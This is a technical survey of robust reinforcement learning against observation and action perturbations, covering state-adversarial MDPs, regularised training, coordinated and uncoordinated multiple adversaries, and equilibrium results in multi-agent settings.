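# Robust reinforcement learning against several adversaries and adversaries that change over time

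## The standard model: one adversary with a fixed rule

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change in response, and it receives a numerical reward that training tries to increase. Typical agents include game-playing programs and robot controllers. Robust reinforcement learning studies agents that keep working under interference. Much of it deals with interference in what the agent observes, such as a position sensor that drifts or an attacker who alters the pixels of a camera image. Researchers model the interference as an adversary, a player who tries to make the agent's reward as low as possible. The agent's reward against the worst permitted interference is then a lower bound on its reward against any other permitted interference.

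Most of the theory assumes a single adversary who applies one fixed rule at every step. In practice, several adversaries may act at once, and one adversary may link its perturbations across time, remember the episode so far (one run of the task from start to finish), or respond to what the agent has learned. The standard model already gives the adversary quite a lot of power, and whether any of these changes makes the adversary stronger depends on how much.

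### False observations, true states

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that move. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards, where a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

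In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic, memoryless policy (one that depends only on the current state) achieves the highest possible value in every state at once.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary to the standard Markov decision process and calls the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. At each step, the environment is in a true state $s$, and the adversary picks a false observation $\nu(s)$ from a perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains the observations it may show in that state. The agent sees only $\nu(s)$ and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$. The next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state $s$. For example, a car with a false GPS reading steers by that reading, but its actual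 position determines whether it hits a wall.

In experiments, $B(s)$ is usually a small box around the true state $s$, so each coordinate of the observation can differ from that of $s$ by at most a budget $\varepsilon$.

The standard model resembles two older models but differs from both. In a partially observable MDP, the observations are noisy with fixed probabilities, whereas in the standard model the noise depends on what the adversary chooses. In a robust MDP, the adversary changes the transitions, while the agent still observes the state correctly.

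Zhang and colleagues' analysis assumes that the adversary is deterministic, looks only at the current state, and follows a rule that does not change over time (Assumption 1). They justified this by noting that attacks at the time computed a perturbation from the current input and a network with frozen weights, and so always produced the same perturbation in the same state. They left adversaries with memory or changing rules to future work. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) still uses the basic set-up, with an attacker who alters only the observation, within an $\varepsilon$-box, and who is imaginary during training and real only at test time.

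### The attacker's problem

Suppose the agent's training is over and its memoryless policy $\pi$ is fixed. The adversary now faces a decision problem of its own, and Zhang and colleagues showed that this problem is an ordinary MDP. The states are the same. The adversary's "actions" are the observations it can show. If it shows $\hat s$ in state $s$, the chance of reaching $s'$ is

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a),$$

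which simply averages over what the agent will do on seeing $\hat s$. The adversary's reward is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed. To keep the adversary inside $B(s)$, the construction attaches a penalty to every forbidden observation, large enough that showing one never pays.

As in an ordinary MDP, there is an optimal attack that is deterministic, memoryless and fixed over time. Assumption 1 therefore does not weaken the adversary against a fixed memoryless agent, provided the permitted observations depend only on the current state. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches the same result in a more general model, where the attacker can intervene at several points within a time step.

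The agent's value under the strongest attack, written $\tilde V_\pi$, is the fixed point of a Bellman operator, a formula that computes the value of a state from the values of the states after it:

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

The minimum over $B(s)$ is the only new element. Each application of $\mathcal{L}$ multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so one can start with a value of zero in every state, try every permitted observation in each state, keep the lowest result, and repeat until the values converge. For a small problem, this gives the exact damage the worst attacker can do to a given policy.

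### Three states and no best policy

Finding the best policy for the agent is much harder, and a toy example from the same paper shows why. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next one in the cycle $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to S_1$. It earns 1 for moving out of $S_1$ or for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed list of transitions contains small errors, but this reading reproduces its values.) The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

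Without an adversary, the best policy is to move in $S_1$ and stay in the other two states, which earns 100 from any state. The adversary shows the agent $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$, and $S_1$ when the true state is $S_2$ or $S_3$. An agent following this policy then takes the wrong action at every step and earns zero. A policy that ignores its observations and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to move or stay earns 50 from every state, because the adversary can't influence it.

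The table gives values under the strongest adversary. The first four rows are from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two come from solving the same value equations for other policies that ignore the observation.

| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
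| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 43 | 85 | 71 |

No memoryless policy is best from all three states. Such a policy would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from $S_2$ and $S_3$, so it must stay with certainty when shown either state. It must also stay with certainty when shown $S_1$, since otherwise the adversary would show $S_1$ in the other two states and lower their values below 100. That leaves only "always stay", which earns nothing from $S_1$, where the coin-tossing policy earns 50. The example also shows that randomising can help here, though it never does in an ordinary MDP, because no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-tossing policy in every state.

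In an ordinary MDP, each state has its own entry in the policy, and improving one entry never hurts another state. The problem arises in an SA-MDP because the adversary can show the same observation in several true states that call for different actions, and the agent has to pick a single response for all of them. Memory does not solve this, as Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) proved with the same example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*. One can still fix the probabilities of the starting states and look for the policy with the best average value.

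### The assumption that restores a best policy

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recovers the best policy by restricting the adversary further. A false observation must lie in $B(s)$ and have the same optimal action as the true state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), which contains an earlier form of the result, calls this the "consistency assumption of policy". Under this restriction, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the strongest adversary in every state, because the optimal action for any false observation is also optimal for the true state. The three-state example violates the assumption because the optimal action in $S_1$ is to move, while the optimal action in the states the adversary may show in its place is to stay.

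Li and colleagues proved that the exceptional states that the restriction excludes all lie within $\varepsilon$ of a tie between optimal actions, or of a jump in the optimal value function at which the best action changes. They consider such states negligible in complex tasks and estimate their volume at the order of $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state dimensions. That seems too optimistic. The estimate suits isolated points, but ties typically form a boundary between regions with different best actions, and the volume of the band around a boundary shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. An adversary also has an incentive to steer the agent into that band. The theorem further assumes a finite set of actions. For a robot whose motor commands vary continuously, the best command usually shifts a little with every change of state, so exact agreement is a much stronger requirement.

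Trained agents fail badly even though the ordinary optimum is robust in most places. The same paper attributes this partly to training, which usually controls the average error of the learned values rather than the largest error. Li and colleagues constructed a task where the average error can be made as small as one likes and the agent acts wrongly in very few states, yet almost every state has a false observation within the adversary's reach that triggers a wrong action. Keeping the largest error small does protect the agent in that task.

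### Penalising sensitivity

Even without a best policy, one can limit the damage. If the agent's action probabilities barely change when the observation changes, the adversary has little to work with. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound:

$$\max_{s}\bigl\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\bigr\} \;\le\; \alpha \,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\bigr).$$

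The left side is the largest loss of value the adversary can cause. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is zero for the coin-tosser, which loses no value.

The original constant was $\alpha = 2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the older proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one of its two terms, and corrected the constant to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the correction raises the constant by only about one per cent. With the same $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, while the bound is 20,000 times the distance, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.005.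 It is mainly useful as a justification for a training method.

That method, regularised training, adds a penalty to the usual training objective for the largest change in the agent's behaviour that any permitted false observation can cause, summed over the states the agent visits. For a policy that outputs a bell curve over motor commands, the penalty is the squared shift in the curve's centre, scaled by its variance. For an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty applies when a false observation could give another action the highest estimated value. Finding the worst false observation is an optimisation problem, which Zhang and colleagues solved either by noisy gradient steps or by computing a guaranteed upper limit on how far the network's output can move.

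The penalty made agents much more robust. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, an agent trained with PPO (a standard algorithm) earned 5,271 undisturbed and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, it earned 6,624 undisturbed and 6,074 under the strongest attack. In the Atari game Pong, changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range lowered an ordinary agent's score from the maximum of 21 to the minimum of −21, while the agent trained with the penalty still scored 21. Training under attack, the alternative, mostly failed. On the one-legged Hopper, a PPO agent attacked at half of its training steps earned only 174 when undisturbed, compared with 3,168 for the ordinary agent. Later work made training against opponents far more effective by alternating between training the agent and training a learned adversary.

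Regularised agents look weaker against attackers with more resources. On the two-legged Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues reported that their better agent scored 2,468 under the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues trained their own agent with this penalty and tested it at the same budget against 2,328 learned attackers. Its worst average score was 401, compared with 6,129 when undisturbed. Because the agents differ, the gap between 2,468 and 401 is not a clean measure of attack strength, but it does show that testing against a handful of attacks can establish little about robustness.

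Some of this weakness can be fixed. The designer normally picks the penalty's weight in advance. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the loss under attack and let the weight rise whenever the estimated loss exceeds that limit. The worst result rose from 401 to 3,866 on Walker2d and from 3,796 to 4,802 on the running HalfCheetah, but fell slightly on Hopper, from 1,129 to 1,074.

### Same optimum, different training

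The ordinary optimum and the robust optimum coincide under the added assumption, but training directly against the strongest adversary does not reliably reach both, as Li, Lv and colleagues reported in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025). On HalfCheetah, an agent given ordinary training scored 5,048 undisturbed and −213 under the worst of six attacks. An agent trained against the strongest adversary scored 1,412 and 1,079, so attacks affected it much less, but it performed poorly even when undisturbed.

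Their explanation is that gradient methods stop where no small change helps, which may be far from the optimum. The strongest adversary lowers the score of every fragile policy, and fragile policies often lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one. Training would have to pass through these low-scoring policies to reach the good one, so it gets stuck at the mediocre one. In a very small example, training from about a third of starting points ended at a poor solution like this.

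The proposed remedy is to train against a weaker adversary, which shows the agent the observation that changes its action probabilities most, regardless of how much reward the agent loses. The method also mixes in some ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, the 2026 conference version reports scores of 4,837 without an attack and 3,181 under the worst attack, compared with 4,780 and 1,443 for an agent trained with the 2020 penalty. On Hopper, the worst-case scores are nearly equal, at 1,340 and 1,286.

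So performance and robustness conflict for two separate reasons. The problem itself creates a conflict when permitted observations mix states that need different actions, as in the three-state example, and no training method can remove it. The rest of the conflict comes from the training method, and a better method can reduce it.

### What "adaptive" means

All of these results assume an adversary with a fixed rule. Papers that drop this assumption often call their adversary "adaptive", a word they use in at least four different senses.

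A *time-varying* adversary changes its rule over time. It may use a different rule at step 10 than at step 5, or switch rules between episodes, perhaps on a schedule that doesn't depend on the agent.

An adversary is *history-dependent* if its choices depend on what has already happened in the episode as well as on the current state. The adversaries that Kaplowitz and colleagues study, for example, choose each false observation based on the episode so far, including what the agent saw and did. A history-dependent adversary can still follow a single strategy that never changes, because the history is an input to that strategy.

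An adversary may observe which policies the agent used in past episodes and change its strategy in response, so the agent's current policy affects the opposition it meets in later episodes. The term *adaptive adversary* is best kept for this case, because the agent's learning changes the problem it is trying to solve.

Finally, someone may train a new attacker from scratch against each agent after the agent has stopped learning. Andam and colleagues call these "adaptive attacks". The attacker adapts during training, but in the test it applies a fixed map from true states to false observations. An agent can therefore face thousands of these attackers without any of them breaking Assumption 1.

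## Several adversaries perturbing one agent at the same time

A delivery robot may face one attacker who feeds it false GPS positions and another who tampers with its camera. Most single-adversary theory applies here, because adversaries who cooperate fully act as one adversary with more options. Adversaries who can't coordinate, or who want different things, may do less damage.

### When several adversaries count as one

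Several adversaries act as one player if they all want the agent's reward to be low, see the same information and follow a common plan. Suppose the first adversary can add any shift $\delta_1$ from a set $D_1(s)$ to the agent's observation, and the second can add any shift $\delta_2$ from a set $D_2(s)$. Together they form a joint adversary with the perturbation set

$$B(s) = \{\, s + \delta_1 + \delta_2 \;:\; \delta_1 \in D_1(s),\ \delta_2 \in D_2(s) \,\}.$$

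The agent reacts only to the observation it receives, so it makes no difference which adversary contributed which part. The results for the SA-MDP therefore hold with this larger set. For example, against a fixed memoryless agent, some deterministic, memoryless joint attack is optimal, and the same Bellman operator gives the damage. If each adversary may also choose a shift of zero, the joint adversary is at least as strong as either alone.

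Game theory uses the same reduction. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) treats a team that can synchronise its moves as a single player whose actions are all the combinations of the members' actions. The number of combinations grows quickly, and three adversaries with ten options each already have 1,000. Some combinations have the same effect, though. If two adversaries can each shift the same reading by anything from −0.10 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01, they have 441 pairs of choices but can produce only 41 different total shifts.

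### Adding up the budgets

Suppose each of two adversaries has a budget of 0.1 per step. If both shift the same reading, their budgets add up and the reading can be wrong by 0.2. With $k$ adversaries, the error can reach $0.1k$.

If one adversary can shift a position reading by up to 0.1 and the other can shift a speed reading by up to 0.1, the joint perturbation set is a square around the true readings. This is the usual $\varepsilon$-box with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Some training methods instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The corners of the square have the greatest length, $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.141$. The maximum is the same when each adversary controls a separate block of readings and can shift its block by a Euclidean length of up to 0.1.

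If only one adversary may act at a time, the perturbation never exceeds 0.1 by either measure.

| Arrangement | Largest error in one reading | Largest Euclidean length | Inside a box of 0.1? | Inside a Euclidean ball of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shift the same reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | No |
| Each shifts its own reading or block | 0.1 | 0.141 | Yes | No |
| Only one acts at a time | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

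The last two columns show which agents are prepared. Training against every perturbation in a box of 0.1 covers everything that two adversaries can do to separate readings, but training against a Euclidean ball of 0.1 does not. Neither prepares an agent for two adversaries altering the same reading. The perturbations used in training must also cover every reading under attack. If the training adversary could alter only the position, the agent is unprepared for a second adversary that alters the speed, even though no reading is wrong by more than 0.1.

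Doubling the error in an agent's reading from 0.1 to 0.2 can more than double the loss. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss is proportional to the largest change in the agent's action probabilities. A shift of 0.2 consists of two shifts of 0.1, so by the triangle inequality the bound at most doubles, provided the agent is also insensitive around the halfway reading. But that reading may not correspond to any state the agent visits. For example, an agent might turn when a reading crosses zero, in a task where the true reading never comes closer to zero than 0.15. An error of 0.1 never changes what this agent does, but an error of 0.2 can make it turn at the wrong moment, and the damage can be as large as the task allows.

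### Attacks on observations and actions together

Adversaries can also interfere in different places. One might falsify a robot's sensor readings while another alters the commands that reach its motors. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who can intervene at four points in each time step, by changing the true state or the agent's observation, action, or reward.

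They treat these interventions as consecutive moves by one attacker. Before each move, the attacker knows what has happened so far in the current time step, and it can forget this when the next step begins. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker again faces an ordinary MDP, now with four moves per time step. Each move is discounted by $\gamma^{1/4}$, so that four moves together give the original $\gamma$. Permitting only the unaltered value at a given point rules out that kind of attack, so the construction covers any combination of these attacks, including attacks on both sensors and motors.

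The adversary that perturbs the motors acts after the agent has drawn its action, so randomising doesn't hide the agent's choice from it. Acting in sequence also reduces computation, because the attacker chooses a false observation first and an altered action later instead of searching through every complete plan for the step. McMahan and colleagues proved that an optimal combined attack can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the task and the agent's policy, provided that there are finitely many possible rewards or the attacker doesn't alter rewards.

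Defence is harder because of false observations. When an attacker can falsify what the agent observes, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. This is true even if nobody alters the agent's actions. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker is purely hostile, the agent can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time. Adding an adversary that falsifies observations to one that only alters actions can therefore make a tractable problem intractable.

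McMahan and colleagues illustrated the attacks on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 whenever it entered a lava cell. The attacker could act only in two regions of the grid. An undisturbed agent earned 3. The optimal attack on its observations reduced this to −100, the attack on its actions to −160 and the attack on the true state to 0. The experiment tested each attack separately. An attacker that could use all three would do at least as much damage as the attack on actions, since it could leave the other two unused. The defended agent knew where attacks could happen, so it avoided them by taking a route between the two regions, and it still earned 3.

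Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, tested mixed attacks on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. At each step, the adversary altered both the agent's observation and its action, within a limit for each. A learned component called the director chose a direction in which to push the agent's behaviour, and two other routines turned this direction into a false observation and an altered action.

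This is a joint adversary with a built-in common plan, but it is restricted because both perturbations must follow from the same direction. A joint adversary that chose the two perturbations separately could try more combinations, so the strongest mixed attack may do more damage than the experiment showed.

Liang and colleagues compared their method, GRAD, with several other training methods. GRAD trains the agent against a growing set of opponents, while one of its rivals alternates between training the agent and training a single mixed adversary. The researchers trained adversaries from scratch against each finished agent and averaged the agent's reward over 100 episodes. GRAD earned the highest average reward on all five robots, leading by more than 20% on Humanoid. When the adversary could change its perturbations only slightly from one step to the next, GRAD led by 30% on several robots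 and by at least 10% on the rest.

These margins compare training methods, so they don't measure how much damage the second kind of perturbation adds to the first. Some of GRAD's lead may come from more training. It trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the alternating methods trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the difficulty of the task.

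### Adversaries that cannot coordinate

Even adversaries who all want the agent to do badly may be unable to coordinate their choices. A small game illustrates how much this can reduce the harm they do. The agent names left or right, and two adversaries each secretly pick left or right. The agent loses 1 if both adversaries pick the side it didn't name, and nothing otherwise. It knows how often the adversaries make each choice but can't see their current picks.

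If the adversaries share a coin toss that the agent can't see, they can both pick left on heads and right on tails. Whichever side the agent names, it is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is 1/2. The adversaries can't force a higher expected loss, because an agent that chooses by tossing its own fair coin loses at most 1/2 on average.

Now suppose each adversary has to randomise alone. The first picks left with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$. The agent's expected loss is $xy$ if it names right and $(1-x)(1-y)$ if it names left, and it chooses the smaller. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product, so

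$$\min\{xy,\ (1-x)(1-y)\} \;\le\; \sqrt{x(1-x)}\,\sqrt{y(1-y)} \;\le\; \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14 .$$

The adversaries reach 1/4 by tossing separate fair coins. They then pick different sides half the time, which leaves the agent safe. With $k$ adversaries who must all pick the same side to harm the agent, the same argument gives $1/2^k$, while a shared coin still gives 1/2.

The general theory of such games goes back to von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*. In these games, a team plays against a single opponent. Its members have identical payoffs and can talk before the game, but must randomise independently during it. In the game above, the two adversaries are the team and the agent is the opponent. Von Stengel and Koller proved that, in games with finitely many choices, the team strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff is always part of an equilibrium,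 and no other equilibrium gives the team more. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extended the existence result to continuous ranges of choices, such as every shift between −0.1 and 0.1, under mild conditions on the payoff.

Adversaries without a common plan can do much worse than 1/4. If both always pick left and the agent always names left, the agent loses nothing. This is also an equilibrium, because neither adversary can cause a loss by switching sides alone.

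Basilico and colleagues showed that, when payoffs are between 0 and 1, coordination can increase the payoff that a team of $k$ adversaries with $m$ choices each can guarantee by a factor of at most $m^{k-1}$. With two adversaries and two choices each, the limit is 2. The left-right game is a worst case because coordination raises the guaranteed payoff from 1/4 to 1/2.

Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, found that adversaries who lose their shared signal get no useful guarantee if they draw their choices independently at the coordinated plan's frequencies. If the plan has both adversaries make some rare choice together 1% of the time, independent draws produce that pair only once in 10,000 rounds. Schulman and Vazirani instead give rare choices more weight. In this example, with two options each, each adversary would make the rare choice at least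 7% of the time, and the pair would come up about once in 200 rounds.

The advantage of a shared coin disappears if the agent has to commit first. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses the same game with coins in place of sides and finds that its value depends on who commits first. Suppose the agent names left with a fixed probability $q$ that both adversaries know. If $q$ is at most 1/2, they both pick left and the agent loses $1-q$ on average. If $q$ is larger, they both pick right and it loses $q$ on average. Either way the loss is at least 1/2, and neither adversary has to randomise. They only need to share a rule for ties, such as picking left when $q = 1/2$.

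In the standard attack problem, the trained agent's policy is fixed, so the best joint attack assigns one combination of perturbations to each true state. If both adversaries know the policy, have settled on the same attack and see the same state, each can carry out its part without contacting the other.

The adversaries need to see the same state to do the most damage. Suppose an agent with a fixed policy names left in state A and right in state B, and the two states are equally likely. Two adversaries who both see the state can make the agent lose every time by picking right in A and left in B. If only the first adversary sees the state, the second has to guess and is correct half the time, so the expected loss falls from 1 to 1/2. A shared coin would not help, because the second adversary would still not know the state.

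A single combined adversary can do anything that separate adversaries can do, so it gives an upper bound on the damage they can cause. The bound is exact when the agent's policy is fixed and the adversaries know it, see the same state and agree on an attack. It may be too pessimistic when the adversaries see different things or must choose their strategies before the agent does.

It would still be risky to assume that attackers can't coordinate. Farina points out that a shared clock is enough. If each attacker feeds the time into the same random number generator, they get matching random choices without exchanging a message. Two malicious programs on the same robot would normally have access to a clock. Unrelated sensor faults have no common plan, so treating them as one combined adversary is more likely to be overcautious.

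The pessimistic model is also easier to solve. In a one-step game, a linear program finds the best coordinated strategy, but Basilico and colleagues describe the best uncoordinated strategy as hard to find or even approximate closely.

### Adversaries with different aims

A team counts as a single player only because its members have identical payoffs, as *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) makes explicit. Attackers with different aims can interfere with each other. Suppose two attackers can each shift a car's position reading by 0.1, but one wants the car to drift left and the other right. Their shifts may cancel out and leave the reading correct, whereas a combined adversary could shift it by 0.2. A guarantee against the combined adversary still holds, because every pair of shifts lies in the joint perturbation set, but it may greatly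 overstate the danger.

A more realistic estimate requires a model of what each attacker wants. McMahan and colleagues allow a single attacker to have its own reward function. For example, the attacker might earn a reward of 1 each time the agent takes the attacker's preferred action, so the agent's loss is only a side effect. The agent then looks for the policy that earns it the most against the attacker's best response, assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the way that harms the agent most. If the attacker is purely hostile, this is a zero-sum game. For other attackers, no general method is known, though working backwards from the last step solves tasks of fixed length in which the agent always sees the true state. With several such attackers, each one's best response also depends on what the others do, so the agent has to consider the equilibria among them.

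In one class of games, adversaries with separate payoffs can still be treated as a single adversary. *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) studies defenders who face several independent adversaries, such as rangers who protect a reserve from poachers. Each poacher's payoff depends on its own choice and the rangers' choices, but not on the other poachers' choices. The rangers want to minimise the total of the poachers' payoffs. A single "macro-adversary" who controls all the poachers and maximises this total gains nothing by correlating their moves, because the total depends only on how often each poacher makes each choice. Any equilibrium against the macro-adversary therefore gives an equilibrium against the separate poachers. The macro-adversary's options multiply with each additional poacher, but the paper's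 algorithm avoids listing them by computing each poacher's best response separately.

Perturbations of a single agent's observations seldom fit this pattern, because the effect of one shift usually depends on the other. Two errors of 0.1 may each be harmless alone but cause a crash when they add up to 0.2.

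## Attacks on teams of agents

Many tasks require several agents to cooperate. In one standard test, three simulated robots must each cover a different landmark without colliding. Suppose a false reading sends one robot towards a landmark that a second robot is about to cover. The second robot should choose another landmark, but its readings are correct and it doesn't know that its teammate has a false one. The damage from a false reading therefore depends on what the whole team sees and does.

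### A separate false observation for each agent

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extended the SA-MDP to teams and called the result a state-adversarial Markov game. The game has $n$ agents who share one reward, which depends on the true state and on everyone's actions. Each agent has its own adversary. In true state $s$, adversary $i$ shows agent $i$ a false state $\rho^i$ from a perturbation set $\mathcal{P}^i_s$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi^i(\cdot \mid \rho^i)$. The probability of a joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ is

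$$\pi(a \mid \rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid \rho^i).$$

The product means that the agents randomise separately and can't compare what they see.

Han and colleagues showed that if the agents' policies are fixed, the adversaries again count as one player facing an ordinary MDP. Each of this player's actions is a list of false states, one for each agent.

Adversaries that falsify observations can show each member of a team a different state, and so produce joint actions that the team would never take in any state it saw correctly. Against a single agent, they can only induce actions that the agent would take in some other state.

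A small game from the same paper shows the effect. Two agents each choose A or B. In state 1 they earn 1 if their choices match, and in state 2 they earn 1 if their choices differ. The game switches to the other state when the choices match and otherwise stays in the same state. The adversaries can show either state to either agent, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Team's policy | Undisturbed, from states 1 and 2 | Under the strongest attack |
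|---|---|---|
| One always picks A, the other picks A in state 1 and B in state 2 | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 |
| Both pick A in state 1 and B in state 2 | 50.25 and 49.75 | 0 and 0 |
| Both always pick A | 50.25 and 49.75 | 50.25 and 49.75 |
| One always picks A, the other always picks B | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

The second and third policies are equally good without an attack, since the agents in each team always choose the same action as each other. Under attack, the second team fails because the adversaries can show state 1 to one agent and state 2 to the other. The agents then choose differently, earn nothing and stay in state 1 forever. The third team's agreement doesn't depend on what the agents see, so the adversaries can't break it. Han and colleagues overlook this difference in their list of cases and give both policies the values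 of the third, but this doesn't affect their conclusions.

No joint policy is best from both states. To be best from state 2, a policy must earn 100 there, which requires the agents to choose differently after every combination of observations. They would then earn nothing from state 1, where tossing coins earns 50. A single agent faced the same conflict in the three-state example.

### Two results about equilibrium

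Game theorists often look for an equilibrium when no policy is best everywhere. Write $\chi$ for the adversaries' joint policy, a star for equilibrium policies, and $-i$ for everyone except agent or adversary $i$. Han and colleagues require, for every starting state $s$, every $i$ and every alternative $\pi^i$ and $\chi^i$,

$$V_{\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i}_*,\,\chi_*}(s) \;\le\; V_{\pi_*,\,\chi_*}(s) \;\le\; V_{\pi_*,\,\chi^i,\,\chi^{-i}_*}(s).$$

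At such an equilibrium, no agent can raise the value by changing only its own policy, and no adversary can lower it by changing only its own. Han and colleagues concluded that this equilibrium does not always exist.

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, reached the opposite conclusion in a very similar model, the Markov game with state perturbation adversaries. Their "robust equilibrium" satisfies the same inequalities, with each agent's value in place of the team's. Both papers assume memoryless policies and finitely many states and actions.

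| | Han and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' rewards | One shared reward | May differ, but the existence theorem assumes one shared reward |
| Adversary's aim | Lower the shared reward | Lower its own agent's reward |
| Adversary's choice | A false state from the perturbation set | An action that a fixed function turns into a false state |
| Extra condition | None | In each true state, every action gives a different false state |
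| Conclusion | An equilibrium need not exist | An equilibrium exists |

The extra condition appears to explain the disagreement. It only gives each false state its own label within a given true state, so an adversary can still show an agent state 1 whatever the true state is. Both papers, however, take the condition to mean that different true states never look alike to an agent. If the adversaries always followed one fixed rule with that property, they would only rename the states, and the task would be an ordinary Markov game (an MDP with several players), which has an equilibrium.

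Han and colleagues' counterexample meets all of He and colleagues' conditions. It changes one rule of the game above so that, in state 1, matching keeps the agents where they are and differing moves them to state 2. If both agents toss fair coins, they match half the time even if one of them changes policy, and the adversaries have nothing to exploit, so coin-tossing is an equilibrium, worth 50 from each state. Han and colleagues argue that equilibrium requires the agents to match with certainty in state 1 and differ with certainty in state 2. That would hold if the agents could change their policies together, but the definition lets only one player change at a time. He and colleagues found the coin-tossing equilibrium in a close variant of the game, and their learning algorithm came within 0.01 of its value after about 7,000 steps.

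The three-state example from the single-agent theory still proves the general claim that an equilibrium need not exist. With one agent, the inequalities would require a policy that is best from every state, and the example has none. Adding a second agent with no influence on the game turns it into a team example.

The three-state example also meets He and colleagues' conditions, so their existence theorem is too broad as stated. Their proof constructs and solves a separate game for each true state. These solutions may prescribe different responses to the same false observation, and the agent doesn't know which true state it is in. Han and colleagues identify this obstacle. The conflict doesn't arise in the coin-tossing games, because tossing a fair coin is a solution in both states.

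Once these errors are corrected, the two papers are compatible, because some of these games have an equilibrium and others don't. Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be worth much less than the agents could earn. In the modified game, two agents who always pick A earn 100 starting from state 1 and 99 starting from state 2, where they lose one reward before moving to state 1. No attack can change either total, yet the coin-tossing equilibrium is worth only 50.

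### The best average over starting states

As with a single agent, one can instead fix the probabilities of the starting states and look for the best average value. Han and colleagues call a policy that achieves this a robust agent policy. Let $\bar V_\pi(s)$ be the team's value from $s$ under the strongest joint attack, and let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the game starts in $s$. The highest average is then

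$$\max_\pi \sum_{s} \mu(s)\, \bar V_\pi(s) \;=\; \max_\pi \min_\chi \sum_{s} \mu(s)\, V_{\pi,\chi}(s).$$

The two sides are equal because the same joint attack does the most damage from every starting state, so the adversaries gain nothing by choosing a separate attack for each one.

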